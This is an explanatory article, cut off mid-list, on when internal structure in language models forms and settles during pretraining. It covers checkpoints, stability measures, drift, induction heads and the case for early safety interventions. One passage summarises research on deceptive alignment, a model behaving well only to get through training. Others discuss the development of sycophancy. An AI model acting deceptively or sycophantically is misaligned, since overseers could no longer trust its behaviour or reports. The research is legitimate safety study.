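# When internal structure settles during pretraining, and whether later training can change it

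## Training stages, checkpoints and the argument for early intervention

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages, first on trillions of words of general text and then on much smaller collections of chosen examples that turn it into an assistant. By comparing copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, researchers have found that some internal mechanisms appear early and change little afterwards, while others are still changing when training ends.

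The difference matters for AI safety because much safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, happens late in training. If the structures that matter are fixed by then, this work comes too late, and developers would have to change the early training data instead, for instance by filtering out harmful documents. This argument has several steps, and each could fail separately. Evaluating them requires some idea of what a model consists of and what each training stage does to it.

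### What training changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. In each training step, an algorithm calculates how each weight (one of the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model) affects the loss on a batch of text, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these adjustments, so when it is close to zero, the model can hardly change, whatever text it is trained on.

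The text passes through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention heads carry information between positions, so an earlier word can affect how the model treats a later one. Neurons work on one position at a time, each responding to some pattern in the activations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 neurons. That makes 1,024 heads and about 350,000 neurons in total. Nobody assigns them functions, so any division of labour among them comes from training.

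### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Most developers keep their training recipes at least partly secret. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. Olmo 3 7B trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, in about 1.4 million steps. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2,000 steps and then declined to a tenth of the peak.

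Next comes midtraining, a short late stage of pretraining on selected data, here 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. In OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues reduced the learning rate linearly to zero during this stage, which took 5 to 10 per cent of the computation. They also ran the stage several times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, so the finished base model does not lie on the path of any single training run. Olmo 3 was then trained on long documents for a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size.

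Everything after that is post-training. It usually has three parts:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests with good responses and learns to imitate them.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request. Training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply the score.

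For the 32-billion-parameter model, training through the end of the long-document stage took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. This difference in duration is poor evidence that post-training makes only small changes to what is already there, since a short stage on concentrated data can change a great deal.

The training stages are also less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked-out reasoning, both typical of post-training, into the midtraining mix. A model can therefore see assistant-like data before post-training starts. When they compared mixes of the same total length with and without this material, the average score on their tests of the base model was 50.7 with it and 48.8 without it.

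### Looking inside

Test scores measure what a model does, and interpretability researchers use a small set of concepts and tools to find out how it does it. A unit is a single component of the model, here a neuron or an attention head. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French.

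A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. In an ablation, they switch a unit off, for example by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and measure what gets worse. In activation patching, they run the model on two different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

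### Checkpoints and the open model suites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints in case training crashes, but for a long time they published hardly any. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted two public checkpoints for the OPT model family, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Their own suite, also called Pythia, has 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so that researchers can study the start of training closely.

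Pythia's models of every size were also trained on their data in the same known order, so a researcher can look up exactly which text a model had seen by any checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a passage's position in the training data affects the chance that the model memorises it, and found that it does not. Other researchers, however, have found that memorisation is strongest near the end of training, so Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on the late data when they removed test questions from Olmo 3's training data. Biderman and colleagues also found that in models of 2.8 billion weights or more, accuracy did not track the frequency of the relevant terms in the training data until after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training.

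They also rewound training and replayed the final 7 or 21 per cent with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This late intervention worked, at least on behaviour, lowering measured gender bias on the benchmark they had targeted.

The first *OLMo* (2024) release added more than 500 checkpoints for models of up to 7 billion weights, with tools for inspecting the data used at each training step. OLMo 2 came with thousands of checkpoints, and Olmo 3 also included checkpoints from post-training. Researchers now routinely compare checkpoints across model families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models from Pythia, two generations of OLMo and the LLM360 project.

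Even a long sequence of checkpoints comes from a single pretraining run. If a circuit appears at step 5,000, the cause could be the data, the random starting weights, or something that happens to every model of this kind. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these causes with a suite of 1,050 models (25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random seeds) and over 30,000 checkpoints. Only the largest models, with 1 billion weights, were trained to the end on all three seeds. For smaller models, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned computation. Even at the largest size, changing only the seed produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points.

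The value of having checkpoints as well as the finished model is clearest when a mechanism changes its role during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stretch of training during which a model scores worse than chance on a test with a repeated name. The model's tendency to copy that name already lowers its score, while the mechanism that will later suppress the copying is still weak. When the researchers transplanted the mature suppressor's weights into the early model, its behaviour moved part of the way towards the mature state. Someone with only the final weights would see the suppressor working and have little reason to suspect the earlier phase.

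### Two pictures of training

AI safety researchers were discussing the idea that early training might determine the outcome before most of this evidence existed, notably on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Evan Hubinger, writing there as evhub (2022), asked in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour gets it through training. Such a model acts just like an honest one during training, so observers can't tell them apart by their behaviour. He therefore asked which of the two training tends to produce.

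Hubinger's answer depended on path dependence, or how much the order in which a model learns things affects the result of training. When path dependence is high, training runs can produce very different models. As evidence, he cited copies of BERT, an older language model, that were fine-tuned on identical data yet differed widely on unfamiliar examples. When path dependence is low, different training runs reach much the same solution. His evidence for this included small networks that do poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learn the exact algorithm, as if their earlier failures had not mattered. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he described the two as parts of a continuum and thought deception likely in both cases.

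A companion post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describes the two extremes in terms of circuits. When path dependence is extremely high, training never deletes early circuits outright, and the finished model still uses them for the parts of the task they first solved. When it is extremely low, new circuits frequently destroy and replace old ones, and the model's broad properties can change drastically late in training.

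If early circuits survive the rest of training, a developer can inspect a half-trained model, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the findings to hold for the finished one. Early interventions would also have strong effects. However, two laboratories with slightly different training procedures might get very different models. If later training keeps replacing circuits, similar procedures should produce similar models, but a reassuring property that had looked stable may vanish in the last phase.

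The post also distinguishes two easily confused questions: whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether one run predicts another. It leaves open how the answers are related. A reply to the post raises the difficult case of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns), which form abruptly and at around the same point in models of many sizes. They form early, but because nearly every run produces them, they are little evidence that small early differences decide the result.

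### The argument, and what would test it

The case for early intervention takes the first of these pictures and draws a practical conclusion from it:

1. Structure that matters for safety forms early in pretraining.
2. Once it has formed, it stops changing.
3. Later training cannot reach it.
4. Therefore, filtering and other safety interventions must come before it forms.

"Structure that matters for safety" covers several things, including a model's ability to recognise a harmful request and its tendency to refuse it. These can form at different times, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

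The natural way to test whether structure forms early is to probe closely spaced early checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of them from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, covering the first 36,000 steps, or about 76 billion tokens. But observation has limits even at this density. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) followed attention heads through 22 checkpoints in each of two Pythia models and concluded that observation could not establish whether a head's structure or its function came first while both were forming. Only intervention could show whether the structure was necessary. The study also found that the head that would end up doing a certain job could be identified only from the final checkpoint. This should concern anyone who counts stable circuits, because a researcher who starts with the circuits that survived and traces them backwards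 will tend to find that circuits are stable.

To show that a structure has stopped changing, researchers compare checkpoints with one another over the rest of training. The learning rate confounds this comparison, because some apparent settling may only reflect training steps too small to change anything. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that in the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, the model's arrangement of meanings differed between checkpoints while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate fell to zero.

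At least one safety-relevant trait does not fit the argument for early intervention: sycophancy, the tendency to give way when a user pushes back. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) separates how much a model yields from which questions make it yield. Models could yield a lot well before the end of pretraining, but the pattern across questions formed mostly in post-training. During pretraining, that pattern never scored above 0.15 in the three model families compared, on a scale where 1 means the final model's own pattern and 0 means no resemblance to it beyond what comes from how the model answers without pressure.

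Whether later training can reach a structure is the hardest of the three to test, because a change in behaviour is not enough evidence. Later training reaches a structure if it changes the structure itself, not just when or how strongly the model uses it. A model that stops giving dangerous answers might have lost the underlying ability or might have stopped using it. Telling these apart requires comparing the model's internals before and after each stage of post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this comparison for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model family Apertus, and reports that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

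Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that what forms early depends on something developers can alter. A circuit that arises early in every run, whatever the data, and then never changes would satisfy the premises, but no filter would prevent it. The conclusion could also be good advice if a premise is false, because early filtering might be cheaper or more robust than later repair even where repair is possible.

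The most direct evidence on whether to intervene early comes from experiments that introduce safety data at different points in pretraining and compare the finished models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best starting point depended on the goal. Starting 20 to 60 per cent of the way through pretraining could make the model more resistant to attacks, while starting at the very beginning made it easier to steer towards safe answers.

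## What it means for a structure to stop changing

The second premise of the argument for early intervention is that a structure stops changing once it has formed. Researchers often report that part of a model has "stabilised", "consolidated" or "converged", but they measure different things, so the same model can be stable by one measure and not by another. For example, it may answer questions equally well at two checkpoints while using different neurons.

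The kind of stability that matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who plans to remove a dangerous ability by deleting particular neurons needs those neurons to keep their roles, but one who only wants to know whether the model will still recognise a harmful request doesn't need particular neurons to keep theirs.

### Four senses of "settled"

A structure can settle in its function, its location, its geometry or its weights:

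- Function has settled when the model's performance on a task stays level. The measure is accuracy on a test, or the loss on chosen tokens.
- Location has settled when the same units keep doing the work. Researchers rank heads or neurons by importance at each checkpoint and see how far the top of one list overlaps with the top of the next.
- Geometry has settled when the model keeps arranging its representations in the same way, so that words or sentences that were close together stay close together. The usual measure is the similarity between the arrangement at one checkpoint and the arrangement at the final one.
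- Weights have settled when the numbers themselves hold still. Here the measure is their distance from their final values.

The standard measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of members two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model has ten heads that are important for a task at step 50,000 and ten at step 100,000, and four heads are on both lists. Six heads are only on the first list and six only on the second, so the index is 4/(4 + 6 + 6) = 0.25. If the model scores 95 per cent on the task at both checkpoints, the function has settled while its location, meaning which heads are important, is still changing.

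The Jaccard index is lower than the share of heads that stayed on the list. Here an index of 0.25 means that 40 per cent stayed, because two lists of equal size with an index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members. Most of the list has changed, but the overlap is still far more than chance would produce. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, compared with the four shared here.

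A structure can stop changing in one of the four senses but not another, because many settings of the weights compute the same thing. If two neurons in the same layer were swapped, along with all their connections, the model's outputs would be identical, although the location and the weights had changed. Similarly, if all of a layer's activation vectors rotated together and the next layer adjusted to match, the distances between the vectors would stay the same. Only the weights allow a safe inference to the other senses, because if they have stopped changing altogether, everything else has too.

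A model's average test score can stay constant while the questions it answers correctly change. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million weights each and tracked their predictions for a million individual tokens across 222 checkpoints per run. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single tokens often rose or fell abruptly, and for some tokens the predictions got worse again over long stretches of training.

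The choice of checkpoints can also make a structure appear to settle. Similarity to the final checkpoint is always highest at the end, because the final checkpoint is identical to itself. Similarity curves can therefore show that one structure reached its final form sooner than another, but not that either would have kept that form if training had continued. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints avoids this problem, but the result depends on how far apart they are. At any stage of training, two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart will usually look more alike than two 50,000 steps apart.

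### Neurons that keep changing places

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) is the most careful test of location so far. It follows 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for" and the built-in function "len", through the pretraining of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. OpenCoder's developers kept the learning rate constant over the 2 trillion tokens studied, so a falling learning rate cannot explain any slowdown.

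At each checkpoint, Wilam measured how much more strongly each of the model's 147,456 neurons responded to a token in its grammatical role than to the same token elsewhere. The 5 per cent with the strongest preference, 7,373 neurons, were counted as carriers of that grammatical element. At the same checkpoint, two sets of prompts built to the same design produced lists of carriers that overlapped by only 84 per cent. Wilam therefore treated 16 per cent turnover as measurement noise and compared checkpoints that were fixed distances apart.

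For 16 of the elements, the grammar determines or narrows down what comes next, as when a colon has to follow "for x in y". Function settled early here: the loss on most of these tokens had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through training. The carriers never settled, and all 169 lists were still changing at the last checkpoint. Turnover in the 20,000 to 30,000 steps after the 84-billion-token mark was 40 percentage points above the noise, and near the end of training it was still 30 points above.

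To test whether the method could have missed settling, Wilam inserted artificial settling points into the measured data. The method detected 99 per cent of the abrupt ones, wherever they were placed between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and nearly all the gradual ones up to 500 billion. It missed gradual settling that began at a trillion tokens or later, so the structure could still have been settling gradually late in the run.

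The model also relied on the neurons on the lists. Removing the current carriers at the end of training raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. When Wilam instead removed the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens, only 14 per cent of which were still carriers, the extra loss was 0.14, too little to distinguish from the effect of a random set. These results rest on 16 elements at most and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that other neurons had taken over the function. The model had also come to depend more on its current carriers, although its performance stayed flat. Removing the carriers of the time at 84 billion tokens had produced an extra loss of only 0.25.

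Of the neurons that dropped off a list, 57 per cent came back at a later checkpoint, compared with 17 per cent of otherwise similar neurons. Wilam interprets this to mean that there is a lasting, larger pool of neurons able to carry the element, while the ones in use keep changing. If so, the element's location is somewhat more stable than it appears from the lists, but a developer who deleted only the neurons on the current list would leave much of the pool in place.

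*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that turnover can differ greatly between models. It compared OLMo-7B, a dense model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same laboratory. In a dense model, every neuron takes part in processing every token. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The paper used 906 facts and associations, such as which city is the capital of which country, and scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer. It then compared the highest-scoring 1 per cent of neurons at neighbouring checkpoints.

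| | OLMoE (mixture of experts) | OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Last reported Jaccard overlap, feed-forward neurons | 44% (step 1.2 million) | 5% (step 600,000) |
| Last reported Jaccard overlap, attention neurons | 58% (step 1.2 million) | 15% (step 600,000) |
| Average correlation between checkpoints in how importance is spread over layers (feed-forward, steps 10,000 to 600,000) | 0.97 | 0.54 |
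| Average loss of performance after removing the top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35% | 96% |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about half a per cent, so even OLMo, the dense model, keeps more neurons than chance would predict. OLMoE's core is stable only in comparison with OLMo's. Its overlap of 44 per cent means that about 61 per cent of the neurons on one list were also on the next. In OLMo the figure was about 9 per cent, although the last row shows that its important neurons were far from dispensable while they were on the list.

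Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE consolidates within the first 100,000 steps, but this describes how importance is divided between layers. Within the layers, the overlap between important feed-forward neurons had fallen to 17 per cent by step 200,000, and then rose for the remaining million steps. Some of that dip may have occurred because the later checkpoints were further apart. Even so, the division of importance between layers can stabilise long before the set of important neurons within them does.

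It is harder to say whether the experts are responsible, because the two models also differ in number of layers, training data and length of training, and there is only one model of each kind. The same issue arises on a larger scale in circuits, where the heads can change while the algorithm they carry out stays the same.

### Layers and word embeddings

Geometry gives a different picture, in which some parts of a model seem to settle much sooner than others. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues measured how the activations in each layer of Pythia-410M changed during training. One of their measures, prompt entropy, captures how widely a layer spreads out the tokens of a text. They calculated how much of the variation between the tokens' activation vectors lies along each independent direction. If direction *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the total, the entropy is

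S = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is zero if all the variation lies along one direction, and log 4, or about 1.39, if four directions share it equally. In the middle layers it fell steadily during training, which means the model was compressing the text into fewer directions. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues connect this with the idea that early layers mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation, a job that stays much the same once learned.

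The evidence that the middle layers kept changing is stronger than the evidence that the early layers settled. A change in entropy shows that the arrangement of the activations has changed, but the arrangement can also change while entropy stays constant, because two quite different arrangements can be equally spread out.

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse pattern in Apertus-8B. At seven checkpoints between 210 billion and 15 trillion tokens, the study estimated the number of independent directions in which representations vary near each text, then tried to predict that number from the text's linguistic properties, such as its length or its share of nouns. In the middle layer, these properties explained 41 to 45 per cent of the variation in that number at every checkpoint. In the early layer, the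 figure moved up and down between 25 and 42 per cent.

The two results are compatible because Domenichelli and colleagues measured how geometry relates to language, and that relationship can hold steady while the geometry changes. They also looked at a later period. Most of Pythia's pretraining run of about 300 billion tokens falls before the first Apertus checkpoint, so "early in training" can mean very different amounts of text in different models.

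Word embeddings allow a more direct comparison between geometry and weights. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for each token before the first layer processes it. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. For each checkpoint, they calculated the distance between the embeddings of every pair of words in a list. They compared these distances with human ratings of word similarity, with grammatical categories, and with the same distances in the final model. The comparison measures how often, given two pairs of words, the same pair is further apart in both sets of distances.

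In Pythia, the embeddings' agreement with a standard set of human similarity ratings approached its final level within 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Their agreement with grammatical categories such as parts of speech peaked at about 15 per cent of training, then fell a little and levelled off. But the embeddings kept moving, and a random sample of 1,000 was still a substantial distance from its final position after step 20,000.

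Some of this later movement had a clear pattern. The pairs of words that drew closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "qubit" and "qubits". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what these words mean. The distances between words also gradually came to reflect how common the words are, throughout training. So the embeddings had settled only in the properties the researchers chose to test first, and they kept acquiring others.

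In OLMo, agreement with parts of speech rose steeply until a similar point in training and then kept rising more slowly, so the peak is not universal either.

The embeddings of frequent words reached their final arrangement sooner than those of rare words. Among the thousand most frequent words, only the top hundred had embeddings that lost all trace of their random starting positions. But a rare word's embedding moved further per appearance than a common word's. An input embedding can change in response to the data only when its token is in the batch, so a rare word's embedding can look stable mainly because the word seldom appears.

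### Features that appear after accuracy levels off

Overlap and distance show that something has changed but not what. Researchers therefore try to break activations down into features and follow each one through training. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. It is less useful for comparing checkpoints, because each checkpoint would get its own dictionary and researchers would have to match entries across them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that this matching is error-prone, since even autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features.

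A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the same text's activations from all of them and computes a single list of feature strengths, f. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

x̂(c) = W(c) f + b(c),

where x̂(c) is the reconstruction for checkpoint *c*, and W(c) and b(c) are learned separately for each checkpoint. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the use of many features at once. Feature number 500 therefore has the same number at every checkpoint, but it can have a different direction and size in each. If its direction has almost no length at the first checkpoint and a large one at the last, the feature emerged in between.

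*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied this method to the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each, from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. It studied subject–verb agreement, the ability to continue "the keys" with "are" rather than "is". In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until the final checkpoint at 286 billion.

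The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint by approximating the effect of setting it to zero. They then divided each contribution by the feature's total across the compared checkpoints. If the resulting scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the feature matters mostly at the third checkpoint.

At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular tokens, such as the fragment "-ans" in words like "vans", or the singular noun "woman". By 4 billion there were features for whole groups of words, including plural nouns for people. Other features became important only after accuracy had levelled off. A feature for prepositions made 99 per cent of its measured contribution at the final checkpoint, and one for nouns derived from verbs, such as "performance", made 82 per cent. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion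 tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, developed similarly. Its early features were often specific to one language, and some later ones were shared by several. It did about as well on the agreement test at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, but the later checkpoint had considerably more features shared across languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet.

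This shift from specific to general features came after accuracy had plateaued, so the plateau did not mark the end of learning. The shift matters for safety because general features may apply to cases that the test did not include. However, Bayazit and colleagues labelled each feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly, which involves judgement. Features from early checkpoints also tend to be harder to interpret, which could account for some of the contrast between early and late features.

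### Does the structure settle, or does the learning rate fall?

A falling learning rate can make a structure appear to settle, and how much it contributes depends on what is driving the change. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the distance it travels in *t* steps at learning rate η is proportional to η*t*. If the pushes are random and partly cancel out, the distance is proportional to η√*t*. If the learning rate is cut to a tenth, consistent pushes need ten times as many steps to move a weight the same distance, and random pushes need a hundred times as many.

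*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning at three learning rates. The model stopped following an unwanted rule at a speed proportional to the learning rate. The underlying representation, measured with a probe, faded at a speed proportional to the square of the learning rate, as random drift would predict. If drift also scales this way in pretraining, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, as Olmo 3's schedule does by the end, would make drift a hundred times slower, even if nothing in the model had become harder to change.

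The learning-rate schedule does not fully explain the slowing. OpenCoder was trained at a constant learning rate, yet its turnover of carriers over 50,000 to 100,000 steps fell from 53 percentage points above the noise to 35. Wilam also tracked the weights of one layer over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Early in training, they moved 65 per cent as far as a random walk would have taken them. Late in training, they moved only 30 per cent as far, because successive steps increasingly cancelled out. The weights also grew by more than 80 per cent, which made each step smaller relative to their size. Some slowing is therefore real, but turnover did not stop under a constant learning rate.

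The effect of a falling learning rate is harder to isolate. In one OpenCoder branch, the developers lowered the rate over the final stretch of training, and turnover slowed for all 169 elements, but they changed the mix of training data at the same time. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* reports convergence in all three of OLMo 2's midtraining runs, but the data also changed as the rate fell, so the two effects can't be separated there either. A clean test would start two runs from one checkpoint, give them identical data, and lower the learning rate in only one.

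A structure that has stopped changing under these conditions may still be easy to change. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves models in a sharper region of the loss, where a small change to the weights does more damage. When the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining for the same number of steps, later checkpoints showed more forgetting if the fine-tuning learning rate was high. In SmolLM, forgetting jumped exactly where the pretraining learning rate began to fall, and the features also drifted further during fine-tuning. The checkpoints that look most settled can therefore be the easiest to disturb, so a lack of change during pretraining does not show that later training cannot change a structure.

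### Stability across random seeds

The discussion above concerns change within one pretraining run. People also call a structure stable when it appears in the same form in separate runs that start from different random weights. The two properties are independent in principle. An attention head could form at step 1,000 and never change again, but do a different job in every run. It is also possible for every run to end up with the same set of heads after changing for much of training.

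Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how consistently similar attention heads appear across training runs. They trained 26 variants of a small GPT-style model, with two to 12 layers, using 50 different seeds for most variants and five for the 12-layer ones. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in another. The researchers therefore matched heads by where they directed attention on 100 prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means that every other run had a head with the same attention pattern.

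In a model with eight layers, the heads in the first layer had an average stability score of 1.0, and those in the fifth about 0.70. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually near the middle, and longer prompts lowered the scores. The models' predictions depended partly on the variable heads, which tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

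This may not be related to the finding that Pythia's middle layers change most during training. The measures are quite different, and Bali and colleagues compared only finished models, so their results do not show when the runs diverged.

Training deeper models with an optimiser that applies a form of weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, made their heads considerably more similar across runs. The models' predictions were almost equally good either way. The residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output, varied less between runs than the heads did. A monitor that reads the residual stream may therefore be easier to transfer between models than one that reads particular heads.

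Predictions are more reproducible still. Chang and colleagues compared the learning curves of individual tokens across their five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93 per cent of other curves were. Predictions that fluctuated more during the last quarter of training also tended to differ more between runs, with a correlation of 0.57. Predictions of frequent tokens fluctuated less and differed less between runs. The correlation is too weak to infer similarity between runs from stability within one, so even if a structure has been stable for most of a run, a developer would have to train the model again from a different seed to learn whether it appears in the same place.

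## Which circuits form early and what becomes of them

Even if the attention heads in a circuit change, the model may still solve the task by the same sequence of steps, which researchers call the circuit's algorithm. An algorithm describes a circuit more specifically than its function does, since two models can perform equally well with different algorithms, but it doesn't specify which heads carry out the steps.

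### How an induction head works

Much of the research on circuit formation concerns one small mechanism, the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the same text. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "Anna Oslo" and later mentions "Anna" again. A model with an induction head tends to predict "Oslo" next, even if the two words never appeared together in its training data.

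An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at every position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets, and the more of its value the head brings over. An induction circuit uses this twice:

1. At "Oslo", a head in an early layer attends one position back and writes information about "Anna" into the activations there. This is a previous-token head.
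2. At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. The key at "Oslo" now carries information about "Anna", so the two match.
3. The later head copies "Oslo" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

Without the first step, nothing at the position of "Oslo" would connect it with "Anna", so the circuit needs at least two layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the released model Qwen3.5-4B by disrupting the first step and then restoring one piece of the computation at a time. Restoring the key at the position of "Oslo" recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring the value or the query recovered almost nothing.

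### Why induction heads appear suddenly

The classic study, Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), followed 34 models through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. It identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raises the predicted probability that the same token comes next.

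They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. Their score was the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply during a short window early in training. In the same window, induction heads formed and the training loss had a visible bump. Changes to the architecture that shifted when induction heads formed also shifted when the score improved. For small models without feed-forward layers (the layers that contain the neurons), ablations gave strong evidence that these heads do most of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

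The suddenness has a fairly simple explanation, which is that no part of the circuit is much use without the others. Cheng and colleagues analyse a toy version in which the circuit's output is the product of three strengths, θ₁θ₂θ₃, and training pushes it towards a target *y*. Leaving out the terms for regularisation and for competing circuits, the loss is

L = ½(*y* − θ₁θ₂θ₃)²,

and the push on the first strength is (*y* − θ₁θ₂θ₃)θ₂θ₃. With a target of 1 and all three strengths at 0.1, the push is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is about 0.22, or 22 times as large. Learning therefore crawls for a long time and then speeds up, although nothing discontinuous happens to the weights.

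Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived similar behaviour for a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that weights that start at zero can move in only 19 directions during training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, one for each step of the induction circuit, and training those three alone gave almost the same learning curve. The three always emerge in the same order, and the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume idealised data and training, so they are a better guide to the order of events in a real pretraining run than to their timing.

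Checkpoints alone can't show which part of a circuit is delaying the rest. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) therefore held chosen activations at set values in every training step, a technique they call clamping, and observed how the remaining parts learned. Their two-layer models saw two images with random labels, then one more image from one of the two classes, and had to give its label. The models guessed between the two labels for a while, with 50 per cent accuracy, before their accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

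Clamping revealed three subcircuits, each of which developed smoothly. Singh and colleagues think the jump comes from the interaction between these subcircuits. One subcircuit does the copying in the last step. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed this copying was easy and concentrated on the matching.

The same experiments showed how replaceable individual heads are. Several induction heads formed, although the task needs only one. Accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent when the researchers removed the strongest head, and also when they kept only that one. They then trained the model with all but one of the second layer's eight heads switched off throughout. Whichever head they kept learned the task, though usually later than the full model did. So a head's place in the finished circuit can depend on how fast it learned compared with the others, and there are spare heads if it later does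 something else.

### The same algorithm on different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined what happens to circuits after they form in ordinary language models. They followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through all 154 checkpoints and 300 billion tokens, using four tasks that small models can learn:

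- Indirect object identification (IOI): after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", predict "Mary" rather than "John".
- Gendered pronouns: after a sentence about Paul, prefer "he" to "she".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", give a number above 32.
- Subject–verb agreement, as in the crosscoder study of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM.

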